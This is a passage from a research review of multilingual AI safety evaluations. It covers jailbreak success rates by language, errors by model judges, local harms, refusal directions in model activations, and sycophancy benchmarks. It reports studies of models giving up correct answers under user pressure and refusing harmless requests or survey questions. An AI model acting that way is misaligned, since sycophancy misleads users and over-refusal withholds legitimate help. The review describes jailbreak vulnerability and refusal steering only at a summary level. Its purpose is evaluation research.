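The other large evaluation relied much more on people. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) described a joint exercise on two models with openly available weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Singapore and Japan led the multilingual tests, which covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes produced more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent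 crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to override a model's instructions). A model judge graded the answers, and experts in each language then reviewed them.

Whether models were safer in English depended on the type of request. Models did worst on jailbreaking overall, particularly outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In the Japanese team's own tests, attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other model 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team found 127 attacks that succeeded in only one language, 98 in Korean and 29 in English.

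On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages. The share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 percentage points lower than in the best other language for one model and 14 points lower for the other. Comparing English with the best of nine languages exaggerates the difference, but both models also did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one set of privacy prompts. On jailbreaking, they did 8 to 10 points worse in French. Averaged over all the tests, French and English differed by only about 1 point.

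Part of the privacy result may come from models misunderstanding the prompts. Many of these prompts came from a Japanese dataset and asked about people in Japan. In one Telugu test, a model garbled the person's name and school and then refused because it had no access to private information. The reviewers had reason to count that as acceptable, but it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a private person whose name it could read.

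The two models also differed from each other, by up to 31 points in some categories in Swahili. In Cantonese, the reviewer saw no significant difference from English in how often the models gave unacceptable answers. In Farsi, reviewers found 21 cases out of 496 where the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. The Farsi answers in these cases were often mostly safe but included one unsafe detail, such as advice to confront a neighbour who was making illegal firearms.

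Reviewers attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers rather than to differences between graders. But each language had only one full run, and some had only one reviewer. The four people who reviewed the Korean answers disagreed significantly in several cases, and the same person sometimes gave a different verdict the second time.

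### What model judges miss

The joint exercise's automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with the model judge on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The most common problem was answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. In Farsi, where refusals often begin with an explanation, the judge also missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer.

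The Japanese team's results show how much this can change an unsafe response rate. The team compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 400 answers from each model.

| Model | Unsafe according to people | Unsafe according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 (20.3%) | 41 (10.3%) |
| Second model | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (2.8%) |

The judge's only errors were accepting answers that a human reviewer rejected. If a judge missed half of the unsafe answers in Japanese but none in English, the two languages would appear to have the same rate of unsafe answers when the true Japanese rate was twice the English one. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, so reviewers who couldn't see them might have disagreed with the judge more often.

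The judge in the larger study, GPT-5.2, seems more reliable, partly because its grading scale has a specific score for refusals that still include harmful details. Two people checked 300 answers and agreed with the judge on 93% and 97% of them. However, they checked only 30 answers per language, and both had worked on the paper and used Google Translate to help grade most languages.

Zhang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 9,450 of the answers. Agreement among the three judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 in English and 0.80 in Korean but 0.68 in Bengali and 0.66 in Javanese. GPT-4o mini's unsafe response rate was 6.6% when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 9.7% when Claude was. For a model with rates this low, the choice of judge may matter as much as the language. The large difference between Grok's English and Bengali rates is much harder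 to explain by the choice of judge.

Many studies give even less reason to trust their judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that never compared their judge with people, relied on evidence from an English benchmark, or reported a single agreement figure for all languages. In one case, the combined correlation with expert graders was 0.948. Even a figure this high could hide a weak result in one language if the judge did very well in the others.

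### Where the gap remains

The older finding still seems to hold for at least some small open models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages, with rates ranging from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but a program translated the prompts and a small model labelled the answers. The most striking figure, 24% for one group of Yoruba prompts, represents six unsafe answers that no Yoruba speaker checked.

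Among larger and newer models, the gap is usually smaller and sometimes absent. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the companies' moderation systems blocked every prompt before it reached the model. This protects users in all four languages, but the resulting perfect scores don't measure how the models themselves would have answered.

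Of the other twelve models, seven averaged a lower score across all four languages than in English alone, three averaged a higher score and two scored the same. Since the four-language average includes English, it understates the differences between English and the other three languages. The scores below for those three languages are calculated from the published averages, assuming equal numbers of prompts in each language.

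| Model | English | Other three languages (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Both DeepSeek models were slightly safer outside English, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, so the DeepSeek result is less likely to be due to chance. Grok 4.3 was not safer outside English. It may differ from earlier Grok models, or the result may depend on the prompts and on which languages are compared with English.

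All four languages in this test are high-resource, so it can't show whether newer models are less safe in languages such as Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues did test those languages, but mostly on the smaller and cheaper models in each company's range. The evidence is weakest for the strongest models in low-resource languages, where the older finding would predict the largest gap. A later joint exercise on AI agents, described by UK AISI, also found that safeguards were only marginally stronger in English overall, and in some cases weaker.

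It is still reasonable to assume by default that small open models, and models facing jailbreaking attacks, are less safe outside English. That assumption is no longer reliable for commercial models, whose safety can depend more on the model family than on whether the language is high- or low-resource.

### What a single rate leaves out

Two languages can have the same unsafe response rate but carry different risks, and a test with one answer per request can't detect the difference. Suppose the rate is 10% in both. In one language, a tenth of the requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. In the other, every request gets a harmful answer a tenth of the time. A user who tries each request ten times will get a harmful answer to 10% of requests in the first language and about 65% in the second. Zhang and colleagues found that low-resource languages are closer to the second case,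 because models more often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on another.

The average also does not show which requests cause the problems. After adjusting for the general difficulty of each language, the researchers estimated that 44% of non-anchor requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. These figures depend on the choice of anchors, but they suggest that a developer could find and fix specific weak points in Javanese that the overall rate does not show.

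A low rate of unsafe answers can also reflect over-refusal, because refusing a harmless request counts as a safe answer. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail requests harmless or mostly harmless based on their wording. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, found both kinds of error in twelve South Asian languages. Some models refused harmless prompts in low-resource scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe content. The same prompt got the same safety verdict across languages only 12.8% of the time. This measure is very strict if it requires all twelve languages to agree. A model that answered safely 84% of the time, independently in each language, would then get about the same result. The share of safe answers, which is easier to interpret, varied by more than 17% between languages.

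Unusable answers and answers in the wrong language make these rates harder to interpret, as they did in the refusal experiments. In the joint exercise, one model answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English. Some of the Telugu answers were so hard to read, or so unrelated to the question, that the reviewer marked them harmless. In Cantonese, one model answered half of the prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin.

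## Harms that are defined locally

A safety norm can fail to carry over to another language, as when a model refuses to explain bomb-making in English but explains it in Swahili. A model can also carry over the wrong norm, applying a rule from one society to people who live under different laws or customs. It may then refuse something they consider ordinary or answer something they consider harmful. The tests so far mostly covered only the first failure, because they treated requests that are harmful in English as harmful everywhere. Translated training data can fix that failure, but it may spread the wrong norm further.

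*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) collects many examples of content whose harm depends on the place. Local law determines whether a question about the best way to consume marijuana is harmful. "Little monkey" is an affectionate name for a baby in some languages but very offensive in Persian. Harm can also depend on history, as in a Filipino prompt that asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, and a model that lacks this context may treat the prompt as an ordinary question about schools.

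### Refusing to describe local opinion

*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of the wrong norm in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The study put 864 questions from two opinion surveys to 26 models and compared the answers with 1.53 million human responses. Twenty-nine of the questions covered subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality. Instruction-tuned models refused these 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for 47 harmless questions on topics such as the importance of family. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, refusals of the sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning, so the later training stages probably cause much of the problem.

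The researchers also read the probabilities that each model gave to the possible survey answers when it refused. These matched the human responses better than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers conclude that safety training blocks knowledge the models already have. But the difference is small, and on average it disappeared across a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. On nine of the 29 original questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately, so refusal did not cause those errors.

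Changing the language of the prompt did not make the answers more local. In Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Accuracy also fell slightly in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. So a developer who wants a model to follow Iraqi rather than Sudanese norms can't rely on prompting in Arabic.

### Training on global and local harms

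Aakanksha and colleagues ran what appears to be the first training experiment to separate global harms from local ones. Native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and labelled each as global or local. Of these, 34% were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

The local label has two definitions. The paper defines a local harm as one that takes cultural or historical context to understand, but the form that the native speakers filled in asked whether the prompt was harmful *only* in specific cultures. One prompt labelled local asks how to threaten Dalits, a group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, so that they leave school. Such a threat is wrong anywhere, but it takes local knowledge to recognise how serious it is. Another asks for ideas to get the French police's funding cut, which many people would consider ordinary politics. According to the native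 speakers' instructions, many earlier submissions had got this label wrong.

For training, the researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and used the language model Command R+ to write variations on them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The native speakers therefore influenced the topics of the training but not which answers counted as better.

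The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in six of the languages, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then with DPO. They compared three mixes: 5,457 safety pairs alone, the same pairs as 15% of a larger set, and 60,000 general pairs with no safety data. All three made the model safer. With the 15% mix, the two steps together cut the unsafe response rate on translated prompts by 54.7%, and GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to ordinary requests 71% of the time. But the model became worse at translation, with its score for translating out of English falling from 32.3 to 25.7.

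They then varied the kind of harm in the 15% mix. The table shows unsafe response rates on the native speakers' prompts. The rates before training are calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

| Safety examples | Local harms, fine-tuning | Local harms, with DPO | Global harms, fine-tuning | Global harms, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3% | 26.3% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
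| Global only | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

Training on either kind of harm clearly reduced the other. With DPO, global examples cut local harms by 59.3%, and local examples cut global harms by 77.8%. Local examples worked better against global harms than global examples did, but this advantage is less certain than the transfer. The paper gives only one result for each mix of training examples, and adding global examples to local ones raised the rate of global harms from 8.0% to 12.9%, which is hard to explain.

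The transfer is less surprising because local harm was defined broadly. A model that learns not to help someone threaten Dalits is also learning not to help with threats in general. The experiment does not show that a model can learn norms that differ between places, such as answering the marijuana question in one country and refusing it in another. Every test prompt counted as harmful, and the researchers did not measure over-refusal.

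With the combined examples, the unsafe response rate fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French, where local harms increased. The researchers have no explanation for the increase.

Native speakers who checked a sample of the answers found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did. They judged 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, and 30.5% after DPO, compared with 30.8% and 14.4% for GPT-4. Training therefore reduced harmful answers by 46% by the human count and 53% by GPT-4's. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be poorly calibrated for local examples, but the human results do not separate local from global prompts, so they can't show whether it is.

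### Refusal signals in four African languages

The languages in that experiment all have a fair amount of training data. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with a new dataset, LoDNA. They machine-translated harmful questions from an English dataset, and native speakers corrected the literal translations. Native speakers then rewrote each translation as a localised prompt with the same harmful intent.

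Because model judges are unreliable in these languages, the researchers looked at the models' internal vectors instead of grading their answers. Earlier work had found that refusal in English depends largely on one direction in these vectors. To estimate it, they took the vector at the last token of each prompt, about halfway through the model, and subtracted the average for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. They did the same in each African language $\ell$ and measured how much of the English signal was present:

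$$r_{\text{en}} = \mu(U_{\text{en}}) - \mu(S_{\text{en}}), \qquad r_\ell = \mu(U_\ell) - \mu(S_\ell), \qquad \text{retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector, $U$ the harmful prompts and $S$ the safe ones. A value of 100% means that harmful and safe prompts differ as much along the English direction as English ones do, and a negative value means they differ in the opposite direction. For literal Twi prompts in Qwen 2.5, the numerator is 20.0 and the denominator is 233.8, so the model retains 8.6% of the signal. Each cell below gives the figure for literal prompts, then for localised ones.

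| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% / 2.4% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% / 4.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | −7.4% / −7.6% | 27.3% / 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% / 6.6% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.2% / 0.5% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

All the figures are below 10% except those for Swahili in Llama. Within each language, the literal and localised prompts gave almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means identical). Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal.

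The low percentages are reasonable evidence that these models process harmful requests in the four languages differently from English ones. It is less clear that the models understand the requests. The safe prompts came from other datasets, including a collection of translated sentences for Twi, so they probably differ from the harmful questions in topic and format as well as safety. These extra differences could lower the retained percentage. They could also push the similarity between literal and localised prompts towards 1, because both calculations subtract the same average for safe prompts.

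Many of the localised prompts are also only slight rewordings. In one Swahili pair, both prompts ask for help opening a fake bank account and differ only in the word for "fake". One would expect high similarity from such pairs whether or not the model detects any harm.

The models' answers suggest that they often didn't understand the prompts. Qwen replied to a Twi prompt in French and guessed that it was Wolof, and Mistral answered an Amharic one with strings that aren't words. The main example of a model understanding a prompt but not refusing it is a Swahili answer in which Mistral offers to find a buyer for stolen goods, but a note beside it describes the model's understanding as limited.

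The results of a check on refusals do not match the internal measure well. The researchers calculated how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry". The average was about 1% for both kinds of prompt, but there is no English figure for comparison. Hausa had the highest refusal probability, at nearly 4%, even though it had some of the weakest internal signals. Swahili had only 0.2%, despite its strong signal in Llama. The refusal check probably misses some refusals, since native speakers found that Llama declined some Swahili requests with different wording.

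A stronger test would change the signal and see whether refusals change too. When Zahraei and colleagues did this by adjusting the refusal direction, the refusal rate went from 0% to 100%. Oppong and colleagues didn't run this test, and they studied only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no specific safety training in African languages. We can't assume their results hold for large commercial models, most of which gave safe answers to most harmful Swahili requests in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

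### Whether localised prompts expose more failures

Studies that grade answers disagree about whether localised prompts are more dangerous than translated ones. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test of harmful requests in African languages, prompts with local names, institutions and situations exposed more failures than direct translations. Simply switching from English to an African language mainly increased deflections (answers that neither help nor refuse) and did not consistently raise the unsafe response rate.

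Neuwinger and colleagues also used templates to produce localised test prompts, but found the opposite for most models. Replacing generic harmful terms with local ones lowered the unsafe response rate in five of seven leading models on one test set and six of seven on another. The average rate fell from 5.3% to 2.6% in Llama 3.3 70B, for example, but rose from 10.1% to 12.2% in Apertus 8B. The results may differ because Neuwinger's team had a language model fit local names into translated English requests, whereas local writers wrote some of the *TukaBench* prompts. Naming a real extremist group may also make the harm easier for a model to recognise.

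Neuwinger and colleagues compared versions of requests that differed only in whether they used local or generic terms. The two versions caused failures about equally often, but of the requests that failed in at least one version, only 40% to 45% failed in both. Testing only translations would therefore miss some failures, even in a model that looks safer on localised prompts.

A model that resists harmful requests may still miss local sensitivities. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 37 models with country-specific attacks and with everyday tasks that contained a hidden cultural problem. Models that did well on one did not always do well on the other. Some models built for local markets had low unsafe response rates only because they failed to engage with the requests.

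### Safety data adapted to local norms

Most benchmarks still use definitions of harm from elsewhere. Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on up to nine criteria. The 27 safety benchmarks averaged 0.81 for local harm categories and 0.44 for dialects and mixed languages. Seven received the full score for harm categories because they derived them locally, and 12 scored zero because they applied Western categories unchanged. The scores involve some judgement, and only 51% matched exactly when a second person rescored 12 benchmarks, although agreement was best on local harm categories.

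"Cultural adaptation" can vary greatly, as the review's examples show. CultureGuard, a set of 386,000 examples in nine languages, replaces American social security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but keeps the original categories of harm. IndoSafety adds seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. On FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark based partly on values such as harmony and benevolence, 53% of ChatGPT's responses were unsafe, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese tests. FLAMES also uses more adversarial prompts, so its cultural content may explain only part of the difference.

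Adapted data can also improve models. Mustafa and Wu report that CultureGuard improved on English-only safety models by 31%. *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (2024) found that training on preferences from people of different cultures significantly reduced harmful answers in several models. Banerjee's thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), includes this work and describes training with DPO and a related method, as well as a dataset built around 12 main cultures.

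Developers can also supply the local norm when the model answers, instead of training a separate model for every country. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a separate model writes the norms that apply to a situation, and an unmodified model uses them in its answer. On SafeWorld, a test of cultural and legal norms, this beat fine-tuning the answering model by 18.0 percentage points for covering the relevant norms and 14.1 for faithfulness. The method still depends on the written norms being correct, and training did not improve the smallest norm-writing model's coverage on SafeWorld. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach to evaluation. It pairs conversations in ten African languages with written safety policies, so a safety classifier has to judge each answer against a stated rule.

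### One standard or several

If the rule can change from place to place, somebody has to decide how much. The case for local standards starts from the fact that people disagree about values. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) argues that this disagreement need not be a temporary stage before everyone converges. A model trained on one society's norms can seem rude or even hostile in another, for example where people value indirectness over blunt honesty. Somebody would also have to set a shared standard. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that RLHF trains on the choices of raters, who are usually not experts in ethics, rather than on an agreed list of values. In the experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues, GPT-4 made those choices.

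The main objection is that local norms may be unjust. If a majority considers it acceptable to keep Badjao or Dalit children out of school, a model that follows majority opinion will help to exclude them. People within a country also disagree, and the people a custom harms may have little say in what counts as the local norm. Even a dataset by native speakers can represent a region unevenly. Mustafa and Wu note that about two-thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark, came from Egypt. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes a more general criticism, that moral relativism offers no way to decide between conflicting moral systems. A developer can't avoid that decision, because the model has to either answer or refuse.

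Some writers take a middle position. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests starting from values that recur across many cultures, such as physical safety and the ability to make one's own choices, while accepting that people interpret even these differently. Mustafa and Wu argue that harm need not be relative just because it is expressed in different ways. Most of the examples above fit this view. For instance, a model needs local knowledge to recognise an attack on the Badjao, but it can refuse to join in without adopting a local moral code.

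The dispute therefore covers only some of the "local" prompts, mainly requests that one society permits and another forbids, such as the marijuana question. A model can also describe a norm without endorsing it, for example by reporting that most people in a country oppose gender equality. Zahraei and colleagues found fewer refusals when they asked how an average person in a given country would answer.

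OpenAI has adopted a version of the middle position. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) calls for AI that respects local laws and reflects local norms and values. But the company's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, bars localisation in products such as ChatGPT from overriding more important principles. OpenAI makes an exception for legal compliance and commits to being open about significant changes, especially when they could affect fundamental human rights. The exception leaves unresolved the hardest case, in which an unjust local norm is also the law.

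## Sycophancy in other languages

Wei and colleagues made models less sycophantic by training them on artificial examples in English. Whether this would help speakers of other languages depends partly on how sycophantic models already are in those languages. Three tests from 2026 seem to conflict on this, largely because they covered different languages and measured different things. In one, every model sided with users more often in languages that its training barely covered. In another, a Qwen model gave in to users six times as often in English as in Japanese. In the third, four models were more sycophantic in Hindi than in English. Only one of the four was also tested on literal translations, and nearly all of its difference came from rewording the prompts rather than translating them. It is unclear how much of what the three tests measured is really sycophancy.

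### Three ways to measure it

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, ran the largest test, with six open models, 38 languages and 1.1 million items. In each item, a user states a view and asks for agreement, for example that an all-meat diet is best and that plants are mostly toxic to people. The researchers wrote two answers to each prompt, one that agrees and one that disagrees or declines. The model doesn't write anything. Instead, the test compares how probable the model finds the two answers, using the average log probability of their tokens:

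$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to token $k$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. An item counts as sycophantic if the agreeing answer has the higher average. Dividing by $N$ keeps a long answer from scoring lower just because it is long. The researchers chose this method because models often write broken text in languages they handle poorly, and a judge then can't tell a sycophantic answer from a confused one.

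The table shows the share of sycophantic items. The unsupported languages are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are nearly absent from standard instruction training.

| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14) | Unsupported (5) | Rise from high-resource to unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 points |
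| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 points |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 points |

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, used multiple-choice questions with known answers. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 100 from Global MMLU, and put them to three models in six languages. After each answer, the user objected in one of four ways: by calling the answer incorrect, by claiming that most people disagree, by expressing doubt, or by making an emotional appeal. The user never proposed a different answer. The main measure is the share of initially correct answers that the model then changed. These are the results for TruthfulQA:

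| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3% | 45.7% | 46.5% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.3% | 30.0% | 45.9% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.6% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 20.5% | 23.0% |

The published confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the four objections to a question as four separate questions. If a model reacts similarly to all four, the intervals should be about twice as wide, or roughly ±11 points for Qwen in English and ±8 in Japanese. Chance could easily explain GPT-5.4 mini's differences between languages, but Qwen's difference between English and Japanese is far too large for that.

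The Hindi test is much smaller. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, adapted Beacon, an English test in which a user states a belief or plan and the model picks either a sound answer or an agreeable one. In one item, the user wants to invest all their money in a single company. Four models saw 50 prompts in each language. They picked the agreeable answer 0 to 4 times in English and 8 to 10 times in Hindi, a difference of 12 to 16 percentage points for each model. (The paper gives Llama 3's Hindi rate as 21.7%, which is impossible with 50 prompts. The counts in its appendix add up to 10, or 20%.)

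### Which languages the tests covered

The two results are compatible because Pokharel and Agrawal's six languages are all in Shah and colleagues' high-resource group. Sycophancy can rise outside that group and still vary a lot within it. If a model were often sycophantic in English but rarely in Japanese, an average over 19 languages would not show the difference.

Studies classify Hindi differently. Shah and colleagues count it as low-resource and Sattigeri as high-resource, while *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models correct users' errors, calls it medium-resource. The higher rates in Hindi seem to support Shah and colleagues' finding, but when Sattigeri gave a Qwen model literal Hindi translations of the English prompts, the model picked the agreeable answer only once in 50 prompts, compared with never in English. Shah and colleagues also used direct translations, but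 a closely related Qwen model was 16.2 points more sycophantic in their low-resource languages than in their high-resource ones.

Chance may explain part of this, since one case in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Hindi may also be one of the easier languages in its group, because Shah and colleagues found less sycophancy in languages that use its script. But the model also has to do different things in the two tests, which probably matters more.

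### Not knowing and giving way

A model can endorse a false claim because it gives way to the user or because it never had the right answer. Pokharel and Agrawal separate these cases by recording the model's answer before the user objects. One of their questions is whether Mother Teresa was alive when she became a saint. The correct answer is no, and there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Keeps it after the objection | Changes it after the objection |
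|---|---|---|
| No (correct) | Robust | True sycophancy |
| Yes (wrong) | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

"Honest uncertainty" here means that the model repeats a wrong answer. The label is too favorable, but the model is at least not deferring to the user. The next table shows how often each outcome occurred on TruthfulQA, averaged over the six languages.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
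|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 24.5% | 40.8% | 60.5% |
| True sycophancy | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.5% |
| Honest uncertainty | 11.0% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Uninformed deference | 41.2% | 26.9% | 14.7% |

Llama and Qwen abandoned a correct answer about equally often, but Llama changed its answers more often overall because more of its first answers were wrong. A test that counted every changed answer as sycophancy would give Llama a rate of 65% and Qwen 50%. In 40% to 45% of the cases of uninformed deference, the model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one. That is only somewhat better than guessing, since a random switch among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time.

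Lack of knowledge can't explain why Qwen gave way so much more in English, because the rate includes only answers that were correct at first. Qwen was also more accurate in English (70%) than in Japanese (60%). Pokharel and Agrawal found that the other models also tended to show more true sycophancy in the languages where they were more accurate. But each correlation comes from only six languages, and a more careful statistical analysis found a clear association in just one of six cases.

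Some answers may change by chance rather than because of sycophancy or ignorance. A model that picked the right option by luck might pick another when asked again, whatever the user said. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), which tests models in healthcare, proposes a sycophancy score that corrects for this instability. A similar correction here would require a condition in which the user only repeats the question.

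Shah and colleagues' test doesn't check whether the model could have answered correctly without pressure. A model that understood no Khmer would choose between the two answers almost at random and get a sycophancy rate near 50%. The average rates in unsupported languages were between 35% and 57%. Much of the rise may therefore come from models losing the ability to tell the answers apart, rather than from a stronger tendency to agree. The same doubt arose about the refusal signals that Oppong and colleagues measured in African languages.

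The results by topic fit this explanation. The rise was about as large on dangerous topics, such as illegal activity, as on harmless ones (19.8 and 18.2 points in Qwen, for example), although Shah and colleagues expected safety training to give some extra protection on the dangerous ones. They conclude that safety training fails uniformly in these languages, but a model that couldn't follow the text would produce the same pattern. Blind guessing doesn't fully explain the results, though, because several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

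Developers need different fixes for these two problems. Training against sycophancy might help a model that agrees with a user's wrong answer despite having the right one, but a model that can't understand the question first needs more text in that language.

### Tokenisation and translation

Rates above 50% could reflect a real tendency to agree, but could also come from how the test scores answers. In Shah and colleagues' tax example, the user calls taxation theft and says smart people find ways around it. Only the agreeing answer repeats "theft" and "smart people". Language models tend to assign high probability to repeated words, even in a language they handle poorly, which would favour the agreeing answer.

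How words are split into tokens may also matter. Tokenisers, the programs that do this, usually break words into more pieces in languages with little training text. In the general-purpose models, Shah and colleagues found more sycophancy in languages that average more tokens per word. They argue that the splitting weakens the model's understanding of the text, so the effects of safety training don't appear. However, the score also depends directly on the number of tokens, through $N$.

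Suppose an agreeing answer has 10 words and a total log probability of −30, and a disagreeing answer has 20 words and a total of −50. With one token per word, the averages per token are −3.0 and −2.5, so the disagreeing answer scores higher. Splitting every word into four tokens would not change this ranking. But if the tokeniser splits each word of the agreeing answer into five tokens and each word of the disagreeing answer into three, the averages become −0.60 and −0.83. The item now counts as sycophantic, although the total probability of each answer has not changed. Rescoring the items with averages per character instead of per token would show how much this matters.

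Translation quality could also differ between the groups of languages. Shah and colleagues used three machine translation systems, one of which translated only into high-resource languages and another only into low-resource and unsupported ones. Two fluent speakers then checked items in each language. Their ratings matched 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many translations were good.

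Most of the low-resource languages are South Asian. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M have training aimed at languages of this kind, and both were about as sycophantic in them as in high-resource languages. Bad translations would probably have raised their rates too, so the increase in the other four models is more likely to come from the models than from the translations. The same comparison can't be made for the unsupported languages, because every model's rate rose in them.

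Shah and colleagues also report that language family and script explain much of the variation between languages. This is weak evidence because they used 10 families and 18 scripts to explain differences among only 38 languages, and a regression with so many categories would fit fairly well whatever caused the differences.

### The wording of the prompts

Sattigeri attributes most of the difference between Hindi and English to culture. Qwen chose the agreeable answer 8 times in 50 with prompts adapted to Hindi speakers and 1 time in 50 with literal translations, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26). Sattigeri tested the literal translations on only this model.

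The published examples suggest that "cultural adaptation" mostly meant changing the level of formality. Several adapted prompts replace an everyday Hindi phrase for "I think" with a more formal one for "I believe". The notes describe this change as more deferential in one example and more confident in another. Some adapted prompts differ from the literal version by a single word, and one is identical to it. That example is also a weak test of sycophancy, because the user correctly says that India has 28 states.

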